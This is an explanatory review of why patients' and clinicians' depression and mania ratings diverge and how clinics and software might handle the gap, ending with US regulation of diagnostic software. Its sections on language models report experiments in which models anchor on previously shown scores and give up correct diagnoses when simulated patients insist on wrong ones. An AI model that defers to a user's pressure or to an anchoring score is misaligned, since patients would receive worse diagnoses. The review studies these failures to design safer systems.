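Adults in a long trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine gave a similar picture. Dunlop, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Concordance between clinician and patient ratings as predictors of response*, subtracted standardized HAM-D scores from standardized self-ratings and again made three groups. Patients with a self-higher gap responded more slowly on the HAM-D during the first phase of treatment (p = 0.004). The groups did not differ in how many eventually responded or reached remission by clinicians' ratings. By the patients' own ratings, they differed a lot over the following months:

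| Gap at week 10 | Remission by self-rating | Response by self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-higher | 32% | 50% |
| Within one standard deviation | 64% | 78% |
| Clinician-higher | 76% | 77% |

These differences have the same problem as the BDI-II result. Someone who rates themselves worse than the clinician does at week 10 must improve more before their self-rating counts as remission. Alternatively, these patients may have been more ill than their clinicians realized. If so, more of them should have become depressed again, but the gap at the end of this phase did not predict recurrence during maintenance treatment. That points toward a habit in how patients rate themselves, although trials usually define recurrence at least partly by clinicians' ratings, which would miss a relapse only the patient noticed.

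The largest positive result comes from *How well do clinicians and patients agree on depression treatment outcomes?* (McCabe, Eudicone and colleagues, 2014), which pooled three antidepressant trials with 2,075 patients. Patients with a clinician-higher gap were more likely to respond than those with a self-higher gap, with an odds ratio of 1.62 (confidence interval 1.17 to 2.25). If half of the self-higher group responded, about 62% of the clinician-higher group would. Among patients whose ratings disagreed, high anxiety was associated with a self-higher gap, so if anxious patients respond less well to these drugs, anxiety could explain some of the difference in response.

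Regression to the mean could also explain some of the gap's apparent predictive power. Many patients with a clinician-higher gap have a clinician's score that was too high that day by chance, so their HAM-D score will tend to fall at the next visit. Patients with a self-higher gap tend to have the opposite error. With reliabilities of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.60, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations in either direction means that the clinician's score is off by about 0.28 standard deviations on average. If the HAM-D has a standard deviation of 5 points at baseline, two patients with opposite gaps of that size would differ by almost three points in measured improvement, even if the drug helped them equally. This could also produce the slower response that Dunlop and colleagues saw on the HAM-D.

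One way to avoid the problem is to rate patients twice before treatment, calculate the gap from the first pair of scores, and measure improvement from the second. Errors in the first pair then can't be mistaken for a response to treatment.

### Suicidal behavior

The gap may matter most for patients whom a clinician considers only mildly ill. Tsujii, Akashi and colleagues (2014) studied 161 patients with major depression, of whom 45 had a mild HAM-D score (8 to 13) but a severe BDI-II score (29 or more). Another 46 had a mild HAM-D score and a lower BDI-II score, and the remaining 70 were not currently depressed by the HAM-D. Patients with a past suicide attempt had 3.57 times the odds of being in the group with the gap, and that group also felt more hopeless than the others.

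The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.12 to 11.37, so the link could be anywhere from trivial to very strong. The attempts were in the past, and surviving one may lead people to rate their own suffering as more severe. Because the study had no group with high scores on both scales, it can't show that disagreement matters more than a high BDI-II score does. It does support the narrower conclusion that a mild rating from a clinician shouldn't reassure anyone when the questionnaire indicates severe depression.

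*Discrepancies between self- and observer-rated depression severities* (Tsujimoto, Tsujii and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same Japanese university, again linked the gap to hopelessness, and to coping with stress mainly through emotion. The research groups overlap, so this is not an independent replication. Hopelessness is also an awkward predictor of the gap because the BDI-II, the self-rating, asks about pessimism and so partly measures hopelessness too.

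In *Self-rated depression severity relative to clinician-rated depression severity*, Mann, Ellis and their colleagues tested whether rating one's own depression as worse than the clinician does is a lasting trait. They assessed 285 people with mood disorders and 457 of their children twice, at least a year apart. After controlling for the clinician's rating, 37.8% of the variation in self-rated depression and hopelessness was stable within a person (confidence interval 31.0% to 46.3%). Parents and children resembled each other much less, at 10.7%. Their self-ratings were positively correlated when both had attempted suicide and negatively correlated when only the parent had.

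This evidence is a little stronger than the Japanese studies' because it covers two points in time, but the link to suicide is still with family history, not future attempts. The 38% stability figure is consistent with Dunlop and colleagues' description of poor agreement as mainly a temporary state that is trait-like in some patients. A single gap is therefore weak evidence of how someone habitually rates themselves. By the usual formula for averaging repeated measurements, the average gap over four assessments would have a reliability of about 0.71, which is enough to start describing someone as usually scoring above the clinician.

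### When patients change their yardstick

A gap can open or close while symptoms stay the same, because patients may come to judge their symptoms by a different standard, which researchers call response shift. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979 after a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterward, but said in interviews that the course had helped. They had probably learned what dogmatism was and now judged themselves more strictly.

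Howard's remedy was the then-test. After the course, people rate how they are now and how they were before it, using their new standard for both. The difference is the measured change. But the then-test relies on memory, and someone who feels better may remember the past as worse than it was.

*Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* describes three kinds of response shift in depression. Patients may redefine depression, for example by counting bodily symptoms they had never connected with it (reconceptualization). They may give some symptoms more weight than before (reprioritization). Or they may use the answer choices differently (recalibration), so that guilt "most of the time" means a different amount of guilt after six months of treatment. *Response shifts in mental health interventions* points out that most psychological treatments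 aim to change how patients see things, so a shift is likely to be part of the treatment.

Suppose a patient and a clinician both rate the patient's depression at 20 on a common scale before therapy. After eight weeks, the symptoms have fallen to 14, and the clinician rates them at 14. The patient has learned in therapy to notice low moods he used to ignore, and he rates them at 18. There is now a four-point gap, with the patient's rating higher, even though neither rater has been careless or dishonest.

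Researchers test for a shift with a statistical model that estimates how closely each answer reflects overall depression (its loading) and how depressed someone has to be to choose it (its threshold). If the same loadings and thresholds fit before and after treatment, there was probably no shift. Three studies reviewed in *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* found shifts, but not all in the same direction. In a trial with 155 patients, recalibration made symptoms look worse after treatment than they were, and more so after psychotherapy than after medication. A study of 1,025 adults also suggested that questionnaires underestimated improvement, but in 320 adolescents, the BDI-II underestimated symptoms.

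If therapy makes patients stricter judges of their own symptoms, self-report will understate its benefit. This may be one reason patients reported slightly smaller effects than clinicians in the meta-analysis of 91 psychotherapy trials. But this bias may be tiny. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* describes a trial of cognitive behavioral therapy for people with diabetes and depression in which low mood became a less important part of what the scale measured. The same happened to a lesser degree in the control group, and correcting for the shift only slightly increased the estimated benefit of therapy.

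Keller and colleagues looked for a shift in their adolescents too. They had to reject equal loadings and thresholds on the BDI-II, but imposing them made the model fit only slightly worse, which suggests a real but small change. The items also became more uniform, with the strongest factor explaining 22.1% of the variation in BDI-II answers at admission and 39.4% four weeks later. This fits the researchers' idea that the adolescents came to see their depression as one problem.

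This explanation doesn't easily account for the clinicians' scale, which also went from three factors to two, while its internal consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.89. As Keller and colleagues acknowledge, trained, masked raters are unlikely to have revised their idea of depression within a month. A wider spread of severity would simplify both scales, but it should probably also have improved agreement on every symptom. The correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.62 for sadness, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for sleep and from 0.29 to 0.35 for appetite. It is therefore plausible that the adolescents changed somewhat in how they judged their moods, but so far this is a minor part of the explanation.

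### Why one difference can't show who is wrong

Let T be a patient's true severity, p the patient's bias and c the clinician's bias, with e₁ and e₂ for random error. The self-report S and the clinician's score C are then

S = T + p + e₁

C = T + c + e₂

and the gap is

S − C = (p − c) + (e₁ − e₂)

True severity, T, cancels out of the gap. Repeating both ratings many times would average out the random errors and leave p − c, but more data of the same kind can't separate p from c, because replacing T with T − k, p with p + k and c with c + k gives the same two scores for any number k. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

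Take a woman whose scores, converted to a common scale, are 22 by questionnaire and 16 by interview. Ignoring random error, all four of these explanations fit:

| What happened | True severity | Patient's bias | Clinician's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rates everything harshly | 16 | +6 | 0 |
| The clinician never asked about guilt or hopelessness | 22 | 0 | −6 |
| Each is partly wrong | 19 | +3 | −3 |
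| She plays her symptoms down, and the clinician misses even more | 26 | −4 | −10 |

In the last row, the patient is under-reporting even though her score is higher than the clinician's. A clinician who took the gap to mean that she was an "over-reporter" might discharge the most severely ill person in the table.

A third source gives another equation. Suppose her sister, who lives with her, rates the depression at 21 on the same scale. If the sister's rating has a bias r, then

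S − R = p − r

C − R = c − r

where R is the sister's rating, again ignoring random error. There are now two differences and three unknown biases, so the third source helps only if there is some reason to think that r is small or known. If r is zero, the patient was about right (+1) and the clinician was five points too low. But if the sister mostly repeats what she hears every evening, r could be +5, and the true severity is 16 after all. The psychiatrists who reviewed disputed PHQ-9 scores for Moon and colleagues were a third source of this weaker kind, since they had only the participants' own stories.

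A measure that doesn't depend on the patient's or the clinician's opinion can still be ambiguous. In the study by Tsujii and colleagues, patients with the self-higher gap did worse on a verbal fluency test (naming as many words as possible under a rule) than mildly depressed patients without it. These patients may have been more impaired than their clinicians thought, which would make the questionnaire right, or they may have had trouble concentrating and filled in the questionnaire badly.

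Gaps between patients' and physicians' ratings are also hard to interpret in rheumatology, even though rheumatologists can compare the ratings with physical findings. Regierer, Karberg and colleagues (2025) compared 0-to-10 ratings of psoriatic arthritis in three German groups of more than 1,700 patients each (*Discordance between patient and physician reported global disease activity in PsA*). Patients rated their disease about two points higher on average than their physicians did, and between 34% and 37% rated it at least three points higher. The gap was larger in people with more depressive symptoms, even after adjustment for age and sex.

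The study doesn't support using a disagreement about joints to detect depression, because patients rated both their own depression and their own disease activity, and someone who gives severe answers on every questionnaire would score high on both. A joint examination or a blood test for inflammation wouldn't settle who was right either. They can confirm a physician's judgment about inflammation, but much of the pain that patients report may have other causes. A third source can settle the disagreement only if it measures what the two raters disagree about.

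### Most flagged patients aren't hiding anything

Suppose a clinic wants to find patients who hide their symptoms, so it flags every patient whose clinician rated their symptoms much higher than the patient did. In this invented example, 50 of the clinic's 1,000 patients are hiding symptoms. The clinic flags 60% of them and 15% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding symptoms | 30 | 20 | 50 |
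| Not hiding symptoms | 143 | 807 | 950 |
| Total | 173 | 827 | 1,000 |

Of the 173 flagged patients, 30 (about 17%) are hiding symptoms. That is more than three times the 5% rate in the clinic as a whole, so the flag is informative. But about five in six flagged patients are not hiding symptoms, and the flag misses 20 patients who are.

A false alarm rate of 15% is a reasonable assumption. If the two ratings correlate at 0.60, about 23% of patients have a gap beyond the noise threshold, and the clinician's rating is higher in roughly half of those cases. Ordinary disagreement alone would therefore flag 11 or 12% of people.

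The 60% is more doubtful, because many patients will hide their symptoms in both ratings and leave no gap. If the flag caught only 20% of patients who hide symptoms, they would make up 10 of about 153 flagged patients, or 7%. Picking patients at random would do almost as well.

The same flag is right more often where concealment is more common. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were hiding symptoms, it would flag 240 people and be right about half of them. If it flagged only patients with a large gap on two separate occasions, some of the same honest patients would be flagged both times, because part of the gap is a lasting trait. If the two results were instead independent, the flag would pick out 18 of the original 50 patients hiding symptoms and only about 21 of the 950 honest ones, so nearly half of the flags would be right.

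With the original numbers, a clinic that phoned everyone it flagged would make about six calls for each person hiding symptoms. That may be reasonable for a phone call, but a flag that is wrong so often can't justify writing "conceals symptoms" in anybody's record.

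## Deciding what to do when the ratings disagree

A gap between two scores doesn't reveal its cause, so software that receives both can't work out which one to believe. It can get the disagreement to the right person quickly, with the relevant facts attached. For depression and mania scales, a sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Look for any sign of suicidal thoughts or mania in either rating. If there is one, alert a named clinician that day, before doing anything else.
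2. Check that both ratings are complete and cover roughly the same days.
3. Compare the ratings symptom by symptom, and mark symptoms that nobody asked about as missing.
4. Ask the patient again about the symptoms on which the ratings differ.
5. Look for a third source, such as a relative (with the patient's permission), medical or work records, or the patient's earlier ratings.
6. Show the clinician both scores, the symptoms that differ and whatever the earlier steps found, without merging the scores into one number.

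There is evidence for the separate steps, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence in a clinic.

### Suicidal thoughts and mania

Any answer above "not at all" on the last PHQ-9 item, or any score above zero on the HAM-D's suicide item, should trigger the alert. For mania, the trigger could be a raised score on the Altman or Young scale, or a relative's report that the patient has stopped sleeping. Any one of these signs is enough, even if the other rating is zero.

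A system that waits for both ratings to agree will miss people. Suppose a questionnaire and an interview each detect 60% of patients with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. If their errors are independent, alerting only when both are positive detects 36% of patients with suicidal thoughts, while alerting when either is positive detects 84%. False alarms among the other patients rise from 1% to 19%. The real gain would be smaller, because patients who hide suicidal thoughts often hide them from everyone, but a phone call to someone who turns out to be safe is a small burden.

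A positive answer to a single screening question about suicide should lead to a proper assessment. In Harding's *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), the physician assistant Erin Crown describes using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale for this because it is more thorough.

Someone also has to receive the alert. The automated psychiatric interviewer in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) stops its ordinary questions when it detects urgent danger, shows a fixed message directing the person to human help, and flags the session for review. The study recorded the messages and flags, but not how quickly anyone responded or whether they followed up. Psychologists who read the transcripts had concerns about how the software handled a crisis in two of its 49 interviews.

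### Missing answers

If a patient scores 8 on the PHQ-9 but skipped one question, the true total could be anywhere from 8 to 11, and the usual cut-off is 10. Software that enters a zero for the skipped question puts the patient below the cut-off without showing that an answer is missing.

The same mistake is easy to make with a transcript. Li and colleagues had models rate two interviews with each student. To keep the models from speculating, they told them to answer "No" with the highest possible confidence when they found no evidence of a symptom. This does little harm in a diagnostic interview that covers every symptom, but in a life history, silence about guilt often means that nobody brought it up.

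Mohammadi and colleagues avoid this by having their software mark each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or unassessed, and by letting it withhold a diagnosis. They tested it on transcripts of interviews with 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists decided that 58 of the transcripts didn't support a diagnosis. The software withheld a diagnosis for 39 of these and proposed one for the other 19. The same language model with simpler instructions withheld a diagnosis for 27. The psychologists read the same transcripts as the software, so they could agree with it even if both missed a question the interviewer should have asked.

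*HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) goes further for the PHQ-8. For each symptom, the system sorts a participant's statements into supporting, contradicting and uncertain evidence, notes when nobody established how often the symptom occurred, and records every step. But it must still score each item from 0 to 3. The version Chen and Peng report as their complete system also adjusts the item scores statistically at the end without changing the record, so a clinician could see a final score of 1 beside the reasons for a 2.

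### Software that has already seen a score

If the software makes its own rating of the interview, it should do so before it receives the patient's or clinician's score. People's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, people guessed that 25% of African countries belonged to the United Nations after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65.

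Language models are also susceptible to anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the instructions described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades. GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.41 points on average and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. A shift of the same fraction of the scale would move a HAM-D rating by about four to seven points.

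Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise ratings. In the models the researchers examined more closely, the presence of an earlier score mattered much more than its size. The models may have been marking down anything that had already failed, more than copying a number. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested the models on a classification task from industry, with human labels as the correct answers. Showing the models an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgments to the wrong answer.

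Telling the model to ignore the earlier score or to reason step by step did not reduce the score's overall effect on grades, although the researchers tested these instructions on only one combination of model and task. The instruction to ignore the score did improve accuracy somewhat in the industry task. It is safer to leave the score out of the software's input, including any mention of it in the transcript, since clinicians often say things like "you got a 6 on the form".

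None of these texts were psychiatric interviews, and nobody seems to have published the direct experiment, which would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model the same interview with a PHQ-9 score of 4, 14 or 24, or no score, and compare its HAM-D ratings. Until someone does, studies that show a model the questionnaire first are hard to interpret. For example, Tieleman and colleagues showed a model users' PHQ-9 scores and asked whether the users' conversations contradicted them. If the model leaned toward the scores it saw, it would have found too few contradictions.

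### Asking the patient again

A follow-up question should be neutral, so that it doesn't suggest which answer is right. The software or clinician can say, "You marked 'not at all' for low mood, and in the interview you talked about stopping work. Can you tell me more about that?" Questions about facts, such as how many hours the patient slept last night, are better still. The record should keep both the first and second answers, because overwriting the first would erase the disagreement.

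A language model that interviews patients may simply accept what they say. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,391 cases from general medicine. After each of nine models made a diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted three times on a wrong one without adding new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right answer. For the close diagnoses, the rates were lower for Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7%), the models that free users of two popular chatbots get.

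Those two figures understate the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, mostly to one the patient hadn't suggested. Simulated patients who voiced mild doubt without naming a disease changed the models' diagnoses more often than most of those who argued for a specific disease. The models were apparently reacting to disagreement itself. A depressed patient who repeats "I'm only tired" disagrees and suggests a close alternative without adding evidence.

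Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, found that six models' accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 7 to 39 percentage points when the patient favored a wrong diagnosis. Instructions to watch for bias helped little and inconsistently. For most models, accuracy recovered by about 10 to 39 points when a separate model that had not talked to the patient read the conversation and made the diagnosis.

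The models date from 2024, and newer ones resist better. The separate model was also designed for reasoning, so part of the recovery may come from using a better model. Splitting the two jobs is still a sensible precaution. Neither study measured symptom severity, and no experiment seems to have tested whether a patient's view of their own illness shifts a model's HAM-D or MADRS rating.

### Finding a third source

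Relatives are often the best third source, even though some only repeat what the patient tells them. Crown finds that family and friends often notice early improvement before the patient does, so a relative's milder account during recovery isn't evidence that the patient is exaggerating.

Asking about behavior can help too. Crown tracked one isolated man's recovery by asking what he had eaten at each meal and how many supermarket aisles he had walked before checking out. His answers were still self-reports, but a relative can confirm such details more easily than a mood rating.

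Recordings of ordinary medical visits look like a promising source, but there is little evidence. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, ran several models on recordings of 1,108 primary care visits from a 2002–2006 trial. The best, a general-purpose language model, had an AUC of 0.774. At the threshold the researchers chose, it flagged 74% of the patients with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and 40% of the patients it flagged had such a score.

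The model's accuracy was measured only against the PHQ-9, so nobody knows how often the model is right when its rating differs from the questionnaire's, which is when a clinic would want a third source. The recording also contains only what the patient and the clinician said to each other, so it isn't independent of either of them.

### Three invented patients

Suppose the patients at a clinic average 14 on the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 6, and 17 on the HAM-D, with a standard deviation of 7. The table shows three of these patients and the average of each one's two ratings, calculated from z-scores for depression and from percentages of each scale's maximum for mania.

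| Patient | Self-report | Clinician's rating | Averaged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed man, 52 | PHQ-9: 6 | HAM-D: 24 | PHQ-9 of 13 |
| Self-critical woman, 29 | PHQ-9: 21 | HAM-D: 11 | PHQ-9 of 15 |
| Manic man, 34 | Altman: 1 | Young: 31 | Young score of 17 |

The first two patients have gaps of −2.3 and +2.0 standard deviations, about twice the noise threshold. Averaging the ratings makes both patients look moderately depressed or close to it, with nearly the same score, and gives each a score that neither rater gave.

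The composed man said politely that he was managing. He marked "not at all" for low mood, loss of interest, slowing and thoughts of death. The clinician gave him 3 for mood because of his face and posture, 3 for work because he was getting very little done, and 2 for slowed speech. The clinician also gave him 2 on the suicide item after he mentioned that he sometimes wished he wouldn't wake up.

That remark is enough for a clinician to contact him the same day, whatever he answered on the questionnaire. The clinician then asks about the four items on which the ratings differ. The patient might explain that he feels numb and wouldn't call it sad, or that he thought his employer would see the form. With his permission, the clinician also asks his wife how he has been eating and sleeping, and checks his weight against earlier records.

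The likely failure is that software treats the PHQ-9 as the screening test and closes the case because the total is 6 and the item on suicidal thoughts is zero. Software that rates the transcript after receiving the PHQ-9 total might also lower its own rating, which would then appear to confirm the PHQ-9 result.

The self-critical woman marked "several days" for thoughts of death or self-harm, though she had denied them in the interview, so she also gets a call that day. Comparing the scales item by item then explains a good part of the gap. She sleeps eleven hours a night and overeats, which gave her 5 points on the PHQ-9 and none on the HAM-D. She marked the maximum of 3 for feeling like a failure, but the clinician entered a zero for guilt and, according to the recording, never asked about it.

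These three items account for 8 of her 21 points without exaggeration on her part. The clinician should ask about guilt, then look at her earlier ratings. If for years she has rated her symptoms much higher than several clinicians have, she may rate herself harshly, but she may also suffer more than an interview shows.

Software that treats the interview as the truth would record mild depression and might label her an over-reporter. If a language model also rates the transcript, it may give zero for guilt because nobody mentioned it. The clinician then sees two ratings that disagree with the patient's, although the model's rating only repeats the interview's omission.

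Suppose a manic man talks without pause, is irritable, and denies that anything about him has changed. His clinician rates him 31 on the Young scale, and he rates himself 1 on the Altman scale. He should see a psychiatrist that day, and his low self-rating shouldn't delay it. Averaging the two scores, after rescaling the Altman score to the Young scale's range, would give 17, which is below the 20 that trials usually require. Averaging z-scores would not help either, because most of a clinic's reference patients are not manic.

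Asking him to fill in the Altman scale again would probably get the same answers. The clinician should ask how many hours he slept on each of the last three nights and what he has bought, then call the person he lives with. The most likely failure is that a monitoring app relying on a weekly Altman score never raises an alert. A chatbot might also accept his explanation that he is just busy. During recovery, his Altman score could rise for a while as his insight returns, so software shouldn't automatically treat that as a relapse.

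### How much to leave to software

Psychiatrists disagree about how much of this work software should do. In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (2026), Christoph Correll, a psychiatrist, proposes that patients talk to an on-screen avatar at home before a visit and complete self-report scales. They would check and correct the resulting summary before the clinician sees it. The software would flag inconsistent answers. Correll treats these as a reason for a full interview, because the patient may have been too thought-disordered to answer reliably.

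Correll's main safeguard is to keep the system from guessing. When it lacks information, such as whether the patient has ever been manic, it can't recommend a treatment and has to ask. This is also the right rule when ratings disagree. Correll has a commercial interest, as he is chief medical officer of MedLink Global, which is developing such a system.

His evidence that the system helps comes from about 40,000 patients. Patients did better when their clinicians had made the choices the system now suggests, but those clinicians may have been better in other ways, or had patients who were easier to treat. *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (Correll, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 84 decision-support products for mental health care. Seven had regulatory clearance in the United States, the European Union or Britain, and those seven had five peer-reviewed validation studies in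 total.

In her clinic, Crown diagnoses patients mainly through conversation, which works because they have come to trust her. She still uses the PHQ-9, partly because insurers want to see scores fall before they pay for a branded drug. Her position and Correll's are closer than they sound, since Correll wants software to take over the repetitive questions so that clinicians have more time to talk.

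They differ most over what should happen when a patient denies a problem. Correll suggests that if a patient has reported no trauma or substance use to the avatar, the clinician may not need to go into it. That saves time, but a patient who hides something from the avatar would then never be asked about it in person. Standardized history-taking gives the clinician useful data, but a patient's "no" to the software shouldn't end the questioning when the other rating suggests otherwise.

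### Labelling patients and telling them about the check

Patients commonly withhold information from clinicians. *MedDialBench* (2026) cites research in which 60–81% of patients said they had withheld medically relevant information, so calling a patient dishonest for doing this would mean calling most patients dishonest.

The signs that software might use to detect concealment are also ordinary. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a system for generating artificial psychiatric intake conversations. Its list of concealment signs includes softening phrases such as "kind of" and "mostly fine", blaming small outside problems, and emphasizing one's strengths. These may be useful instructions for a simulated patient, but a detector based on them would flag many people who really are mostly well, along with the composed man. *The Average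 Patient* found that feigning is no easier to detect from ordinary symptoms.

A label such as "conceals symptoms" also stays in the record, where the next clinician reads it before meeting the patient, as does any software that uses the record. Earlier labels affected Kapetanovic and colleagues' models, so the next rating may not be independent of the label. The record should instead describe the disagreement: "PHQ-9 6, HAM-D 24, same day; differ on mood, interest, slowing and suicidal thoughts; patient says he feels numb, not sad."

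One argument against telling patients that software checks their answers for inconsistency is that those who want to hide or exaggerate symptoms would take more care to be consistent. A warning might also make frightened patients disclose less. No study seems to have tested either effect for this kind of check. In the study by Mohammadi and colleagues, volunteers consented to an interview led by AI and could skip questions or stop, but they didn't receive their individual reports. Not sharing reports is acceptable in research, but harder to justify in a clinic that acts on the results.

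On balance, clinics should tell patients that they check the questionnaire against the interview. Keeping the check secret has very little benefit because it can't identify liars, and patients who discover it may stop answering honestly. A short explanation can say that the two often differ for innocent reasons and that someone will ask about any differences. It should also say who will see the answers and when the clinic would act on them without being asked. The considerations are different in a disability or criminal case, where people have more to gain from deception, but an assessor can disclose that checks exist without revealing which answers count.

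### What US regulators allow

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease, as the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, without reference to any disease, is exempt. The FDA's definition of a mental health diagnostic, as quoted by the legal news site Mondaq, covers both stand-alone tests and devices intended to contribute to assessing or monitoring a patient. Software can therefore still meet the definition when a clinician makes the final decision.

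By November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. Its executive summary reports that none were for mental health uses, and counts fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI. The "none" is too sweeping, because the summary's definition of mental illness includes autism, and Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, written for the app maker Veisund, counts six AI autism aids on the agency's own list. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), from the same meeting, also lists authorized aids for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and diagnosing autism.

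The head of the FDA's device center said more narrowly that no authorized device used generative AI for a mental health condition, and that statement holds up better. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026) found it still true in late September 2026, when the list had grown to 1,614 authorizations. So no chatbot is authorized to diagnose depression or mania, though a company can apply for authorization. A device with no existing equivalent may go through De Novo review.

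Software for clinicians has more regulatory freedom. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA said it would ease enforcement for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, adds that clinicians must be able to review the basis of the recommendation themselves, and that wellness products must not imply a diagnosis. A system that shows a clinician two scores and the items behind them fits these conditions better than one that reports a merged score.

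On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they reach the market. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, under the proposals, oversight would depend on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Tools for patients might face tighter controls, because patients are less able to spot errors. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November. The proposals don't yet change what a developer may sell.
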